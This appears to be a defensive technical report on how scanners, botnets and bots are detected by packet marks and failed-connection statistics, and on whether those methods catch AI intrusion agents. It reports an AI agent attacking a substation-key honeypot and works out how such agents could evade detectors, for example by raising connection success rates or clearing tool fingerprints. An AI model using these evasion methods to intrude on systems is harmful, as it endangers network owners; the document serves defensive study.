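# What Scanner and Bot Detection Teaches About Spotting AI Intrusion Agents

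## What a defender can observe of scanners, bots and AI intrusion agents

Much of the hostile traffic on the internet comes from automated programs. For over twenty years defenders have recognised these programs by small technical traits, such as an odd value in a packet (the unit in which networks carry data), and by behaviour, such as contacting thousands of addresses that never answer. Defenders now also face AI intrusion agents, which are language models that break into computer systems by choosing and running tools, reading the results and deciding the next step.

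A defender rarely has access to the attacker's machine and must rely on telemetry, meaning records of packets, connections, web requests, logins and commands. Whether the older techniques still work against an AI intrusion agent depends on how much of the agent's behavior appears in those records.

### Four older kinds of automation

A scanner is a program that probes many addresses, ports or web paths to find reachable or vulnerable services. (A port is a numbered entry point on a machine; web servers usually listen on 80 and 443.) ZMap, an open-source scanner from 2013, can probe every address in IPv4, the internet's older numbering scheme with about four billion addresses, from one machine with one command. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) measured its use at a network telescope, a block of unused addresses that receives only unsolicited traffic. ZMap sent 35.4%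 of the TCP packets that arrived there from internet-wide scans in the first quarter of 2024. (TCP is the protocol beneath most web and login traffic.) Most ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers. Criminals also use ZMap, and variants of two botnets have built it into their malware.

A botnet is a set of compromised machines directed by one controller. Mirai, the best-known example, infected over 600,000 home routers, cameras and similar devices in late 2016. Bursztein describes how it spread in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Each infected device scanned random addresses, tried a fixed list of 64 default logins on any device it found, and reported each success to central servers. Those servers also sent the infected devices commands to flood particular sites with traffic. Mirai's author later published the source code, and other groups started their own copies.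 Bursztein's team eventually counted 33 clusters of control servers that shared no infrastructure, so a defender who recognised Mirai could no longer tell from that alone who was running it.

Credential stuffing means trying username and password pairs leaked from one site on other sites. It works because people reuse passwords, and each successful attempt, taken alone, is a correct login. Malwarebytes' *Chick-fil-A loyalty accounts hijacked using stolen passwords* (2026) describes an attack in which automated logins hit the fast-food chain's website and app between June 17 and June 19, 2026. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a much longer attack, which ran for at least five months and exposed data on 155,592 UK customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe.

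A web bot is a program that requests or operates web pages without a person controlling it. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that bots produce 30% to 50% of all web traffic. Much of this bot traffic is legitimate. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, is a simple bot that fetches the raw text of pages. OpenAI's crawlers often identify themselves in the User-Agent header, a line in each web request where the client software gives its name, but a client can give a false name. More elaborate bots use a framework such as Playwright to control a real browser, so that a script can click buttons and fill in forms.

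The categories overlap (Mirai was a botnet that scanned and guessed passwords), and in all of them a programmer made most of the decisions in advance. Mirai used the same 64 logins regardless of how the device replied.

### Model, harness and tool

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) divides an attacking agent into a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, including commands to run, but cannot send packets itself. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the output, often after shortening it. It also stops commands that take too long.

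The standard programs that the harness runs should count as a third layer, because they usually send the traffic. Nmap scans ports, curl sends web requests from the command line, and an SSH client opens a command session on a remote machine. Administrators use all three daily.

One exchange from Pasquini and colleagues' experiments shows how the layers fit together. The agent used Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. Its target was a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspect. The honeypot imitated a server holding secret keys for electrical substations, and it used MCP, a protocol that lets AI agents call outside services.

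1. Kimi-K3 wrote a command that called curl with an opening message for the server.
2. OpenClaw ran the command on the attacking machine.
3. curl built the web request, added its own headers and sent it.
4. The server refused it with an error, because the headers did not state that the caller accepted JSON, the data format the service replies in.
5. OpenClaw passed the error back to Kimi-K3, which wrote a corrected command. The new request arrived 8.3 seconds after the run's first contact, and the server opened a session.

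The honeypot's log has two entries for all of this, one per request. The defender could not see steps 1 and 2 or most of step 5. Every request in the run carried the label curl 7.88.1, which anyone running that version of curl would also send. The message did contain the name "kimi-k3", but only because the honeypot required a model name to open a session, which an ordinary server does not.

A defender can see the requests that reach the target and, if the attacker gets in, the commands that run on it. The defender can't see the model's reasoning, the operator's instructions or the messages between the model and its harness. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the model and harness behind a real campaign from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had left exposed by mistake. These hidden parts can still leave indirect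 traces. For example, if a harness kills slow commands after a set time, a defender who delays the server's response will see the connection drop at that moment.

### Fingerprints and behavioral heuristics

Detection techniques fall into two families. The first relies on fingerprints, which are sets of observable traits that identify a piece of software whatever it calls itself. Many fingerprints rest on a tool default, a setting or behavior that stays the same unless the user changes it. Until early 2024, ZMap by default wrote the number 54321 into an identification field of every packet it sent, so telescope operators could recognize its traffic from that number alone, even in a single packet.

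A fingerprint only works for software that somebody has already catalogued, and only while the trait doesn't change. Durumeric and colleagues' count missed modified copies of ZMap that left out the number, so the 35.4% is best read as a minimum. ZMap's maintainers then changed the default, which removed the fingerprint for anyone who updated, whether or not they knew about it.

A behavioral heuristic is a rule that flags activity by what it does over time, such as how often its connections fail or how many accounts one address tries in an hour. It can catch software that nobody has seen before, but the defender has to watch for a while and pick a threshold. A patient attacker can stay under the threshold, and a harmless program that behaves like an attacker can cross it.

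Both families make mistakes, and the same terms describe them. A true positive is an alarm about what the defender is looking for, and a false positive is an alarm about something harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that a detector wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all examined events that are what the defender is looking for. When the base rate is very low, even a detector that seldom errs will raise mostly false alarms, because harmless or irrelevant events far outnumber the rest. The number of such events is growing. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026) cites a rise in scanning from 11 million packets a day in 2015 to 345 million in 2024.

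Whether an alert is a false positive depends on what the detector is meant to find. An alert on a ZMap packet from a security company is a true positive for a detector of ZMap traffic but a false positive for a detector of criminals.

### Four things a signal may identify

A signal in telemetry may point to the tool, the harness, the model, or only to the fact that someone is attacking.

| Identifies | Example | What remains unknown |
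|---|---|---|
| The tool | curl's name and version in a request header | Who or what ran curl, and why |
| The harness | A delayed request that the caller drops at the harness's usual time limit | The model, and whether someone set that limit by hand |
| The model | Characteristic wording in text that the agent writes into a form | The harness, the operator and the operator's purpose |
| An attack by anyone | Someone tries a canary credential, a planted key or password with no real use | Whether a script, a person or a model tried it |

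Most overclaiming in this area comes from treating evidence for one row as evidence for another. A request from curl is evidence that the sender used curl, but showing that a language model sent it takes further evidence. Showing that the request is an attack takes a different kind of evidence, since plenty of curl traffic is routine maintenance.

The last row is the least specific, but it is often the most useful because a defender can keep an intruder out by locking the account or cutting the connection, without knowing what was on the other end. Pasquini and colleagues want to identify the model and harness for longer-term purposes, so that defenders can track which ones appear across attacks and test their defenses against software that attackers use.

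### What it costs the attacker to change a signal

A signal also has to last. The security analyst David Bianco supplied the usual way to think about this in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), written after a report on a Chinese hacking group had given defenders a large stock of technical clues. Bianco thought that almost nobody was using them well. Once defenders respond to a clue quickly enough, the attacker can no longer use whatever produced it, so the value of a clue lies in how much trouble that loss causes. The pyramid ranks the kinds of clue from least trouble to most:

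- **File hashes**, short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different code.
- **IP addresses**, which a competent attacker swaps with very little effort.
- **Domain names**, which the attacker must register and host, and which can take a day or two to become visible everywhere.
- **Network and host artifacts**, meaning distinctive leftovers in traffic or on a machine. Bianco's example is a scanning tool whose User-Agent header is off by one space. Blocking that header forces the attacker to work out what gave the tool away and then fix it.
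- **Tools.** If defenders can spot a tool in many different ways, the attacker has to find or write another and learn to use it.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures**, the attacker's way of working. Detection at this level leaves the attacker to learn new behavior or give up.

The ranking has held up well enough that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense built a detection methodology on it in 2023. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes that methodology. The ranking and the four targets above give two questions to ask about any detection technique: what does the signal identify, and how hard would it be for the attacker to change it?

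The second test fits AI intrusion agents less well in two ways. Bianco's "tools" level mostly covers software that attackers bring with them, such as custom backdoors. An agent that works through curl and SSH loses little when defenders learn to recognise curl, and a defender who blocks curl also blocks legitimate users. Bianco also measured the burden on attackers by the hours people spend on diagnosis, rewriting and training. In the honeypot run above, Kimi-K3 corrected a faulty header within seconds of starting. It was fixing a formatting error and had no detector to evade, but removing a telltale User-Agent is the same sort of edit. Indicators in the middle of the pyramid may therefore be easier for an agent to change than they were for the attackers Bianco had in mind. How much easier needs to be tested, since an agent first has to notice what gave it away, and a defender who stays silent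 gives it no error message.

### Two claims about what makes agents different

The case that AI intrusion agents will slip past the older techniques rests on two claims.

Agents use ordinary tools, so a fingerprint of the tool doesn't distinguish them from everyone else who runs it. The all-curl run supports this, as does a test in which Fayolle and colleagues sent OpenClaw to their own websites. OpenClaw drove a normal copy of Chrome, and it opened encrypted connections in ways that Chrome also did when a person was using it. But an ordinary tool may still stand out if its setup is unusual. The same researchers could tell all six of the web agents they tested from humans, and from one another, by combining traits of the network connection, the request headers and the browser.

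The other claim is that agents adapt to results. A fixed script that meets an unexpected refusal repeats itself or stops, and many behavioral heuristics count those repeats and failures. An agent can read the refusal and try something better. The Kimi-K3 run again gives mixed evidence. The model repaired its rejected request, but when it moved on to a second substation, it reused texts it had written for the first, changing only the site's name. Agents also repeat themselves, then, and a heuristic may be able to use such patterns.

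Human intruders also run curl and read error messages, so even if both claims hold, a defender could use these features to tell agents from scripts but would need another way to tell agents from people.

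## Marks that scanning tools leave in packets

ZMap's 54321 is one of several constants that betray a scanner, and most of them come from the way fast scanners reach their speed.

### Why fast scanners build their own packets

A normal program opens a TCP connection to a server through its operating system, which sends a packet called a SYN. The server answers with a reset if the port is closed or a SYN-ACK if it is open. After a SYN-ACK, the operating system sends an ACK to complete the connection. Each SYN contains a sequence number, normally a random 32-bit value, and the server's answer contains that number plus one. The operating system keeps a record of every connection to match answers to requests and resend lost packets.

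Nmap, the older general-purpose scanner, tracks every host it has contacted, waits for timeouts and retransmits. Keeping those records for billions of addresses takes too long. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) describes a scanner that writes its own packets and bypasses the operating system's networking code. By default, it sends one probe to each address and keeps no record of it. In the paper's tests, ZMap scanned the IPv4 address space in under 45 minutes, more than 1,300 times faster than Nmap on its most aggressive default settings, and found an estimated 98% of the machines that were listening.

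A scanner that keeps no records still has to tell answers to its probes from unrelated traffic. ZMap computes a check value from the target's address and a secret chosen for that scan, then spreads it over the source port and the sequence number. Both come back in the server's answer, so ZMap can repeat the calculation and discard whatever doesn't match. An outsider who lacks the secret can't do the same. Other fields and other tools are easier to read, and Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues (2024), in *Have you SYN me?*, tested for these patterns:

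- **ZMap** wrote 54321 into the identification field, a 16-bit number that normally helps to reassemble packets split in transit.
- **Masscan**, a fast scanner from 2014, fills the same field by combining the target's address, the port and the sequence number with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. All three inputs are visible in the packet, so anyone can check the result.
- **Mirai** uses the target's address as the sequence number.
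- **Nmap** disguises its sequence numbers with a secret but reuses that secret within a session. XORing the sequence numbers of two packets from the same machine cancels it out, and the upper and lower halves of the result are then identical.

### One packet through the Mirai test

An IPv4 address looks like four numbers but is really one 32-bit number, the same size as a sequence number. SIDN Labs uses the target 62.210.75.75 as a teaching example:

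62 × 256³ + 210 × 256² + 75 × 256 + 75 = 1,053,969,227

Mirai sets each probe's sequence number to the destination address written as an integer, so a probe to 62.210.75.75 has the sequence number 1,053,969,227. A defender who captures the packet can convert the destination address and check whether the two numbers match. The infected device can use the same match to recognise replies without keeping a list of its probes. The target's reply has the acknowledgement number 1,053,969,228, and the device can subtract one and compare the result with the address the reply came from.

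An ordinary SYN with a random sequence number has a 1 in 2³² chance (about 1 in 4.3 billion) of passing this test. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, applied it to about 370 billion packets that arrived at 4.7 million unused addresses between July 2016 and February 2017. Chance alone would produce about 86 matches, but the paper found 116.2 billion. But a match proves only that the sender numbers its packets this way. Before Mirai appeared, three addresses had sent such probes, and one belonged to the security company Team Cymru, which was running regular scans of port 443.

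The ZMap and Masscan tests are much weaker on a single packet because a 16-bit field has only 65,536 possible values. If ordinary packets had random values in that field, each test would match about 5,300 out of 345 million packets a day by chance. Checking more packets from the same sender solves this, since the odds of two chance matches in a row are again 1 in 4.3 billion.

### What the marks showed at network telescopes

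Traffic reaching a network telescope comes from a scan, a mistake or an attack elsewhere. This last kind is mostly replies from victims whose attacker forged a telescope address as the sender. Researchers filter it out by keeping only packets that try to open a connection. Scanners need replies, so their probes carry real sender addresses.

Griffioen and colleagues recorded 45 billion scan packets between 2015 and 2024 on an average of 71,536 unused addresses. They counted a scan when one source reached at least 100 of those addresses at an estimated internet-wide rate of 100 packets a second or more. The share of scans with each tool's mark swung widely:

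| Tool | 2015 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nmap | 31.7% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0.006% |
| Masscan | 0.5% | 0.7% | 20.5% | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Mirai and its descendants | – | 46.5% | 14.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| ZMap | 2.1% | 1.1% | 13.1% | 3.7% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of scans with the four marks rose from about 17% to about 64%, while the share of packets with them fell from more than 95% to 39%. A few very large scanners send much of the traffic, so the packet share can fall sharply when a handful of organisations change their software.

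Durumeric and colleagues found that ZMap accounted for 35.4% of TCP scan packets in early 2024, but its share varied widely by country and target port. ZMap's mark was on 66% of scan packets from the United States and 69% of those from Britain, but on 2% from China and less than 0.5% from Russia. ZMap sent 12% of the probes to port 23, the Telnet port that Mirai attacks, 69% of those to port 80, and 99.5% of those to a port that MikroTik routers use for remote management. The researchers attribute the high American figure to security companies. The low Russian figure could mean either that scanners there use other tools or that they use copies of ZMap that don't leave the mark.

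Organisations that publicly announce their scanning, such as security companies, made up 0.16% of the sources in the ten-year study but sent almost a third of the packets. Griffioen and colleagues warn that unless researchers remove this traffic first, they end up analysing each other's scans instead of those of attackers.

The marks are also useful for filtering out scans. Most scanning addresses, except those of the announced organisations, don't reappear, so a blocklist of addresses is out of date by the time anyone receives it. A rule that matches a mark works whatever address the packet comes from. Griffioen and colleagues suggest using such rules to drop routine scans before they reach analysts who already have too many alerts.

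### Recognising ZMap by the order of its targets

A user can delete the 54321 by changing one line of code. The order in which ZMap visits addresses is more fundamental to its design. Visiting them in numerical order would flood one network after another, so ZMap jumps around the address space. It picks a multiplier, multiplies its current position by it, divides the result by a prime slightly larger than 2³², and keeps the remainder as its next position.

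With the prime 11, the multiplier 2 and a start at 1, the same procedure gives the positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, and then 1 again. Each position from 1 to 10 comes up exactly once before the sequence repeats, and the scanner has to store only its multiplier, start and current position. A different multiplier can give a different order.

Mazel and Strullu (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing ZMap scans*, worked out the multiplier from the order in which probes arrived. If a defender owns positions 3, 8 and 9 in the small example and receives probes at 8, then 9, then 3, the multiplier 2 fits because, starting from 8, it reaches 9 before 3. The multiplier 6 doesn't fit because it reaches 3 first. On the real internet there are about 1.1 billion possible multipliers, and with few observations one of them will fit by chance. Mazel and Strullu therefore required probes to 20 addresses.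 The chance of a false match is 16% with 14 addresses but about 9 in a billion with 20, because the 19 addresses after the first can arrive in roughly 10¹⁷ different orders.

The method was tested on a small telescope's records from 2014 and 2015 and on two days of traffic from a Japanese backbone link in 2017. It recognised 28.5% of the scans that the 54321 mark showed to be from ZMap. For TCP scans at the telescope, it recognised 41.5%.

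Mazel and Strullu attribute the misses to three causes. Packets sometimes arrive out of order. A user can run several sending threads at once, which mixes several sequences together. A user can also exclude a custom list of addresses, which shifts the correspondence between positions and addresses by an unknown amount. Some scanning organisations confirmed that they kept such lists. Trying every possible shift for a single scan would take about 15 days on one processor core. Griffioen and colleagues decided against using address order at their telescope because computing it for every source was infeasible.

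Among roughly 600,000 scans without the 54321 mark, the method recognised three as ZMap. They came from neighbouring addresses, probed the same port over the same period and used the same multiplier. ZMap normally draws a new multiplier for every scan, so the three machines were almost certainly sharing one job, and whoever ran it had removed the mark. The order in which scans probe addresses can therefore link several machines to a single run, which comes closer to identifying an operator than any of the constants does. Even allowing for a method that misses most scans, finding only three suggests that few ZMap users hid the mark in those years.

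### How the marks wore off

Mirai's mark became less consistent within months, as groups that copied its code kept the scanning routine but changed its details. *Spoki* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2021) tracked one such detail, the time-to-live value, a counter that drops by one at every router so that lost packets eventually disappear. The original Mirai started it at 64. By December 2016, some variants used much higher values but still had the telltale sequence number. The researchers think that later malware copied the scanner while avoiding the exact fingerprint.

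The Mirai and Medusa variants that adopted ZMap between 2021 and 2023 made two marks less reliable. A probe with ZMap's mark could now come from an infected camera, and probes from a Mirai infection no longer always carried Mirai's mark.

ZMap's address order changed too, though mainly for engineering reasons. When several machines shared a scan, each used to take every nth position in the sequence. The developers kept making errors in calculating where each machine should stop, so in 2017 they gave each one a consecutive stretch instead. More recent versions can scan many ports in one run and draw from a larger sequence of address and port pairs, so a test written for addresses alone would have to be changed for those scans.

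ZMap's developers explain in *Releases* that they dropped the constant in early 2024 "to prevent fingerprinting of scan traffic". The same release let ZMap copy the TCP options (connection settings) that Ubuntu, macOS or Windows would send, with Ubuntu as the default. The first version of ZMap sent no options, which was itself unusual. The developers also had a practical reason to add them, since Durumeric and colleagues had found that probes without options reached 1.5% to 2% fewer web servers. The notes for the current stable release, 4.4.0, published in May (ZMap, 2026), list no return to the constant.

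Durumeric and colleagues also checked whether using the fixed number 54321 had reduced responses to their scans. In April 2024 they scanned a tenth of IPv4 with the fixed number and with random ones, and the share of servers that answered did not differ significantly. Hardly any networks with web servers appear to have been blocking packets that contained 54321, although the number had been public for over ten years and researchers had found it useful for counting scans.

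The new default probably explains part of the fall to 39% of packets in 2024, but it cannot explain all of it, because Griffioen and colleagues had already seen standard tools declining in 2023, before the default changed. They attribute the fall to scanning organisations that stopped using the easily recognised version, but also consider it possible that more scan operators now write their own tools. In both cases, the absence of a mark is now little help in judging whether a standard scanner sent a packet.

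### Looking for the second contact

A network telescope that never answers records only the first probe. Fast scanners usually work in two phases. The first finds open ports with packets the scanner builds itself, and the second returns to those ports through the operating system's normal networking code to read the service's response or attack the service. Spoki, which Hiesgen and colleagues built, answers the first probe and waits for the scanner to return.

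Spoki also looks for traits that aren't specific to one tool. It treats a SYN as irregular if its time-to-live is above 200, if it has no TCP options or if its identification field is 54321. Common operating systems start the time-to-live lower and do send options, so the first two traits suggest a custom-built packet even when the tool is unknown. At one large telescope, the share of packets with a high time-to-live grew to about 80% over seven years. Only 5% of irregular packets had 54321 in the identification field.

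From April to June 2020, about 30% of the sources that contacted Spoki's addresses showed the two-phase pattern. Three quarters of the return visits came within one second at the American site and within three seconds at the European one. In 31% of two-phase events at the American site and 42% at the European one, the visitor also sent data, which included plain requests for a web page and code that would make a vulnerable device download malware.

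The researchers expect that stateless scanning will always leave some recognisable trait in its packets, even if defenders have to update their list of traits. ZMap has since made detection harder by dropping the constant and copying a common system's options, which removes two of Spoki's three criteria. The two-phase pattern is more durable, because a scanner that keeps no connection records has to come back to talk to the service. Spoki could detect this pattern only because it answered the first probe quickly. In early tests, delays of more than five seconds lost about 45% of the completed connections.

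### What an agent's scan would reveal

When an AI intrusion agent launches Masscan, the packets contain Masscan's computed field, because Masscan builds the packets and the model only writes the command. The same holds for an old copy of ZMap. A defender can therefore recognise the scanner as before, but the mark doesn't show whether an AI agent launched it.

Many agent actions leave no such mark. The agent in the honeypot run described earlier reached its target with curl, which leaves packet-building to the operating system. Even Nmap builds its own probes only when it has administrator rights; without them, it opens ordinary connections through the operating system. In these cases, a defender has to rely on other traits, such as the headers in a web request or many failed connections.

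Telescopes would mostly miss agents that choose their targets. The telescope in the ten-year study covered about one in 60,000 IPv4 addresses, so an agent that probes only a single company's network would never send it a packet. *Scanning the Scanners* (Richter and Berger, 2019) warned that telescopes may severely undercount scans aimed at particular networks. An agent may not need to scan widely, because companies such as Censys already scan every port on the internet and let others search the results.

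For the same reason, telescope counts can't show how often agents scan widely. A rise in ZMap traffic could come from agents, new security products or a botnet. Telling them apart would require records from the attacker's side, such as the commands a harness ran.

The time between the two phases might help distinguish an agent from a fully scripted scanner. The scanner returns within seconds, whereas an agent that waits for a scan to finish, reads the list and then picks a target would probably take longer. But a person working by hand would also take longer, and an agent could write a script that does both phases at once.

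The old tests may still be useful inside an organisation's own network. Two packets are enough to recognise an Nmap scan there, and few people outside the IT department have a reason to run one. If Nmap's mark appears in traffic from an accountant's laptop, the defender should investigate, whether a person, a script or a model issued the commands.

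## Detecting scanners by their failed connections

When an agent connects through the operating system, its packets don't carry the marks of a scanning tool, but a defender can still see which addresses it tried and whether anything answered. Legitimate users mostly connect to machines by name, and the name leads to a server that exists. An attacker exploring an unfamiliar network has to guess, and many guesses hit an address that no machine uses or a port where no service is listening. Intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic for signs of attack, can count these failed connections.

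### Many destinations in a short time

The earliest rules ignored whether connections failed and flagged any source that contacted N destinations within T seconds. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) gives several examples. The 1990 Network Security Monitor flagged any source that connected to more than 15 addresses within a set period. Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system, had a default limit of 5 addresses or 20 ports within 60 seconds.

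A scanner can avoid such a rule by slowing down. At four addresses a minute, it never reaches Snort's limit but still covers a network of 256 addresses in 64 minutes. An agent can slow a scan this much with one Nmap command-line option. The defender can lengthen the period to catch slower scans, but then the rule also flags more web crawlers and proxies (machines that forward requests for many users), which contact many servers for ordinary reasons.

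Distributed scanning evades the rule without slowing down. If each of 100 machines in a botnet probes 15 addresses, together they cover 1,500, and none of them exceeds the Network Security Monitor's limit.

For common services such as the web and SSH, the open-source system Bro (now called Zeek) counted only the addresses where a source's connection failed. By default it raised an alarm at 100 distinct addresses, though the two laboratories that Jung and colleagues studied had lowered this to 20. One of them, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL), automatically blocked the sources that Bro flagged. LBL reported that attackers usually compromised a machine within hours when the blocking broke down, compared with days to weeks when it worked.

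### The threshold random walk

Jung and colleagues wanted to catch scanners well before they tried a twentieth address. They examined day-long connection records from LBL, which used about 4% of its 131,836 addresses, and from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which used 42% of its 512. The share of a source's attempts that failed was a much better sign of an attacker than the number of failures, which didn't separate attackers cleanly from other sources, partly because scanners work at very different speeds. Most sources that the laboratories had not already identified as hostile either succeeded at every address they tried or failed at every one.

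They built a detector, the threshold random walk, on this finding. It keeps a likelihood ratio for each source, which starts at 1 and measures how much more likely the source's record would be if the source were a scanner than if it were harmless.

1. When a source tries a local address for the first time, the detector notes whether the connection succeeded. It ignores further attempts at the same address, so a program that keeps retrying one broken connection adds only one failure.
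2. It multiplies the ratio by the probability of that outcome for a scanner, divided by its probability for a harmless source.
3. If the ratio reaches an upper threshold, the detector flags the source as a scanner. If it falls to a lower threshold, the detector classes the source as harmless. Otherwise it waits for the next new address.

The thresholds come from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed this kind of test during the Second World War to judge ammunition from as few samples as possible. They depend only on the error rates that the defender will accept:

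upper threshold = target detection rate / target false positive rate

lower threshold = (1 − target detection rate) / (1 − target false positive rate)

With a target detection rate of 0.99 and a target false positive rate of 0.01, the upper threshold is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 and the lower one is 0.01 / 0.99 = 1/99. A scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a harmless source to produce any record that raises an alarm, so the chance of flagging a harmless source is at most 1 in 99 if the assumed success rates are right.

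Jung and colleagues assumed that a first contact succeeds with probability 0.8 for a harmless source and 0.2 for a scanner. The corresponding failure probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so each outcome changes the ratio as follows:

failure: 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

success: 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4

Four straight failures raise the ratio from 1 to 4, then 16, 64 and 256. It passes 99 on the fourth failure, and the detector raises an alarm. If the third contact succeeds and all the others fail, the ratio goes 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the detector raises the alarm after the sixth contact. Four straight successes lower the ratio to 1/256, and the detector classes the source as harmless.

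The calculation doesn't use the time between probes, so waiting an hour between them doesn't help a scanner evade detection unless the detector has deleted its record in the meantime. Keeping records for long periods takes memory, which an attacker could exhaust with a flood of packets from forged addresses.

The detector can miss distributed scans because it judges each source address separately and needs at least four contacts to flag one. A group of 86 machines can cover a 256-address network without raising an alarm if each sends only three probes. Jung and colleagues suggest adding up the records of sources that are partway to an alarm. An earlier system, SPICE, grouped related probes over days or weeks, but it needed far more processing.

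### How it compared with Snort and Bro

Jung and colleagues replayed the recorded connections through all three detectors. For LBL, leaving out worms and other traffic that Bro's scan detector did not cover there, the results were:

| | Threshold random walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners detected | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Alarms that were correct | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Average addresses contacted before the alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

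At ICSI, the threshold random walk found 99.2% of scanners and the other two methods found 2.9% each. None of the three raised any false alarms.

The detection rates overstate how well the threshold random walk detects scanners. The researchers had no independent list of scanners, so they labeled 692 of the 813 in the LBL comparison as scanners because connections to at least about 80% of the addresses they tried had failed. The threshold random walk also relies on failed connections, and the paper calls the argument "nearly circular". Bro had flagged the other 121. The threshold random walk detected all of them after an average of 4.0 addresses, so the gain in speed does not depend on the circular labels.

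In a wider test that included worms, the method wrongly flagged 33 of the 2,811 harmless LBL sources that had contacted at least four addresses, or 1.2%. Web crawlers and proxies accounted for 29 of the 33. Few of the alarms were false because hostile sources made up about 83% of the sources that contacted at least four addresses at the laboratory's edge that day. Hostile sources are much rarer inside an organisation. If one of 5,000 office machines held an intruder and the false positive rate stayed at 1.2%, the defender would get about 59 false alarms along with the true one.

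Faster detection also flagged nearly 14,000 sources in a day, too many for LBL's blocking system, which couldn't handle thousands. An attacker can also exploit automatic blocking by forging a business partner's address on failed probes to get the partner blocked. LBL kept a list of important outside machines that it would never block.

### What an agent knows before it connects

The method detects ignorance of the network, and an agent may have ways to reduce its ignorance before it connects to anything. With the settings above, a failure and a success cancel out exactly, so the detector decides when one kind of outcome leads the other by four. If more than half of a source's first contacts succeed, the ratio tends to fall towards "harmless". If each contact succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of an alarm is (1 − s)⁴ / ((1 − s)⁴ + s⁴). This gives the following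 results:

| First contacts that succeed | Chance of an alarm | Average first contacts before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.6% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 83.5% | 13.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 16 |
| 60% | 16.5% | 13.4 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 6.6 |

Raising the success rate from 20% to 60% therefore cuts an attacker's chance of detection from almost certain to about one in six. A source that strictly alternates between failures and successes is never classified, because its ratio only moves back and forth between two values. *New Sequential Methods for Detecting Portscanners* (2012) lists such potentially endless waits among the method's main drawbacks. The defender can set the detector to assume a higher success rate for scanners, but the 2004 paper estimates that raising the assumed rate from 20% to 40% more than doubles the number of contacts needed to catch one.

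An agent can easily cross the halfway point by reading about which machines exist before it connects to them. An agent that has broken into a web server might find a configuration file that names a database, a mail server and a log server, and an internal wiki page that names a code repository. If it connects to those four and all of them answer, the detector classes it as harmless. The web server probably contacted some of them long before the break-in, so the agent's connections to those machines would not be first contacts. An agent outside the network can look up the organisation's DNS records, which translate names into addresses, or buy scan results from a company such as Censys.

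Human attackers can do all of this too. Jung and colleagues warned in 2004 that a scanner could mix its probes with connections to known servers. But a language model can read hundreds of pages of documentation in minutes, at little cost to the operator.

Documentation can also mislead an agent, since old files name servers that no longer exist. Outdated information affects harmless users too. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot re-examined the method because hosts and services on many networks now come and go. If a company often replaces its servers, its own staff will make more failed connections and be harder to distinguish from scanners.

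An agent that explores by trial and error lacks this protection. If it runs Nmap across a network where 4% of addresses are in use, its first four connection attempts will usually all fail. However, the alarm works only if the traffic passes a sensor, and connections between machines on the same local network may never reach one at the network's edge.

The original detector also stops examining a source once it classes that source as harmless, so an agent that knows this could visit four known servers and then scan freely. A defender can correct this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that a source can't build up credit from earlier successes. Under the same assumptions, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would then trigger an alarm after about 41 first contacts on average, but a harmless source that succeeds 80% of the time would also trigger one eventually, after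 about 560. Few office computers contact that many new internal addresses, though an inventory program might.

Detectors can also work without counting failures. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) applies the same kind of sequential test to how quickly a machine contacts new destinations. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combines the test for failures with a limit on the rate of new connections. An agent that knows every address in advance could still trigger a rate test if it contacted them quickly, but it would not if it visited only a few servers an hour.

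### One server, many web paths

The threshold random walk gets almost no evidence from an agent that attacks a single server, because the attack involves one destination and therefore one first contact. Jung and colleagues deliberately left out scans of many ports on one machine. The speed of these attacks also makes them harder to detect. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a 400-run study, agents built on four models launched their first exploit after about 30 seconds. The initial Nmap commands and the models' computing time took up most of that. The study recommends detecting the reconnaissance phase instead of patterns specific to a model, but warns that the 30-second figure may not apply elsewhere.

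Defenders can also count failed page requests on a single web server. The server normally returns a 404 error when someone requests a page that does not exist. A visitor who follows the site's own links rarely gets this error, but a program that guesses paths such as /admin or /backup.zip from a long list may cause hundreds. The likelihood ratio works here if the defender replaces "first contact with an address" with "first request for a path" and estimates new probabilities from the site's records.

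Here too, an agent will fail less if it first reads the site's links, JavaScript code and any public documentation of its interfaces, which contain many valid paths. Harmless crawlers can also cause 404s by following outdated links to pages that have moved. Some web applications return a normal page for every path, valid or not, so there are no 404s to count.

### Denied calls in the cloud

Cloud providers let customers list, create and change resources through API calls, which are requests from one program to another. Each credential permits only certain calls, and the provider can log the calls it refuses. An intruder with a stolen credential often doesn't know what it permits and may try many calls to find out.

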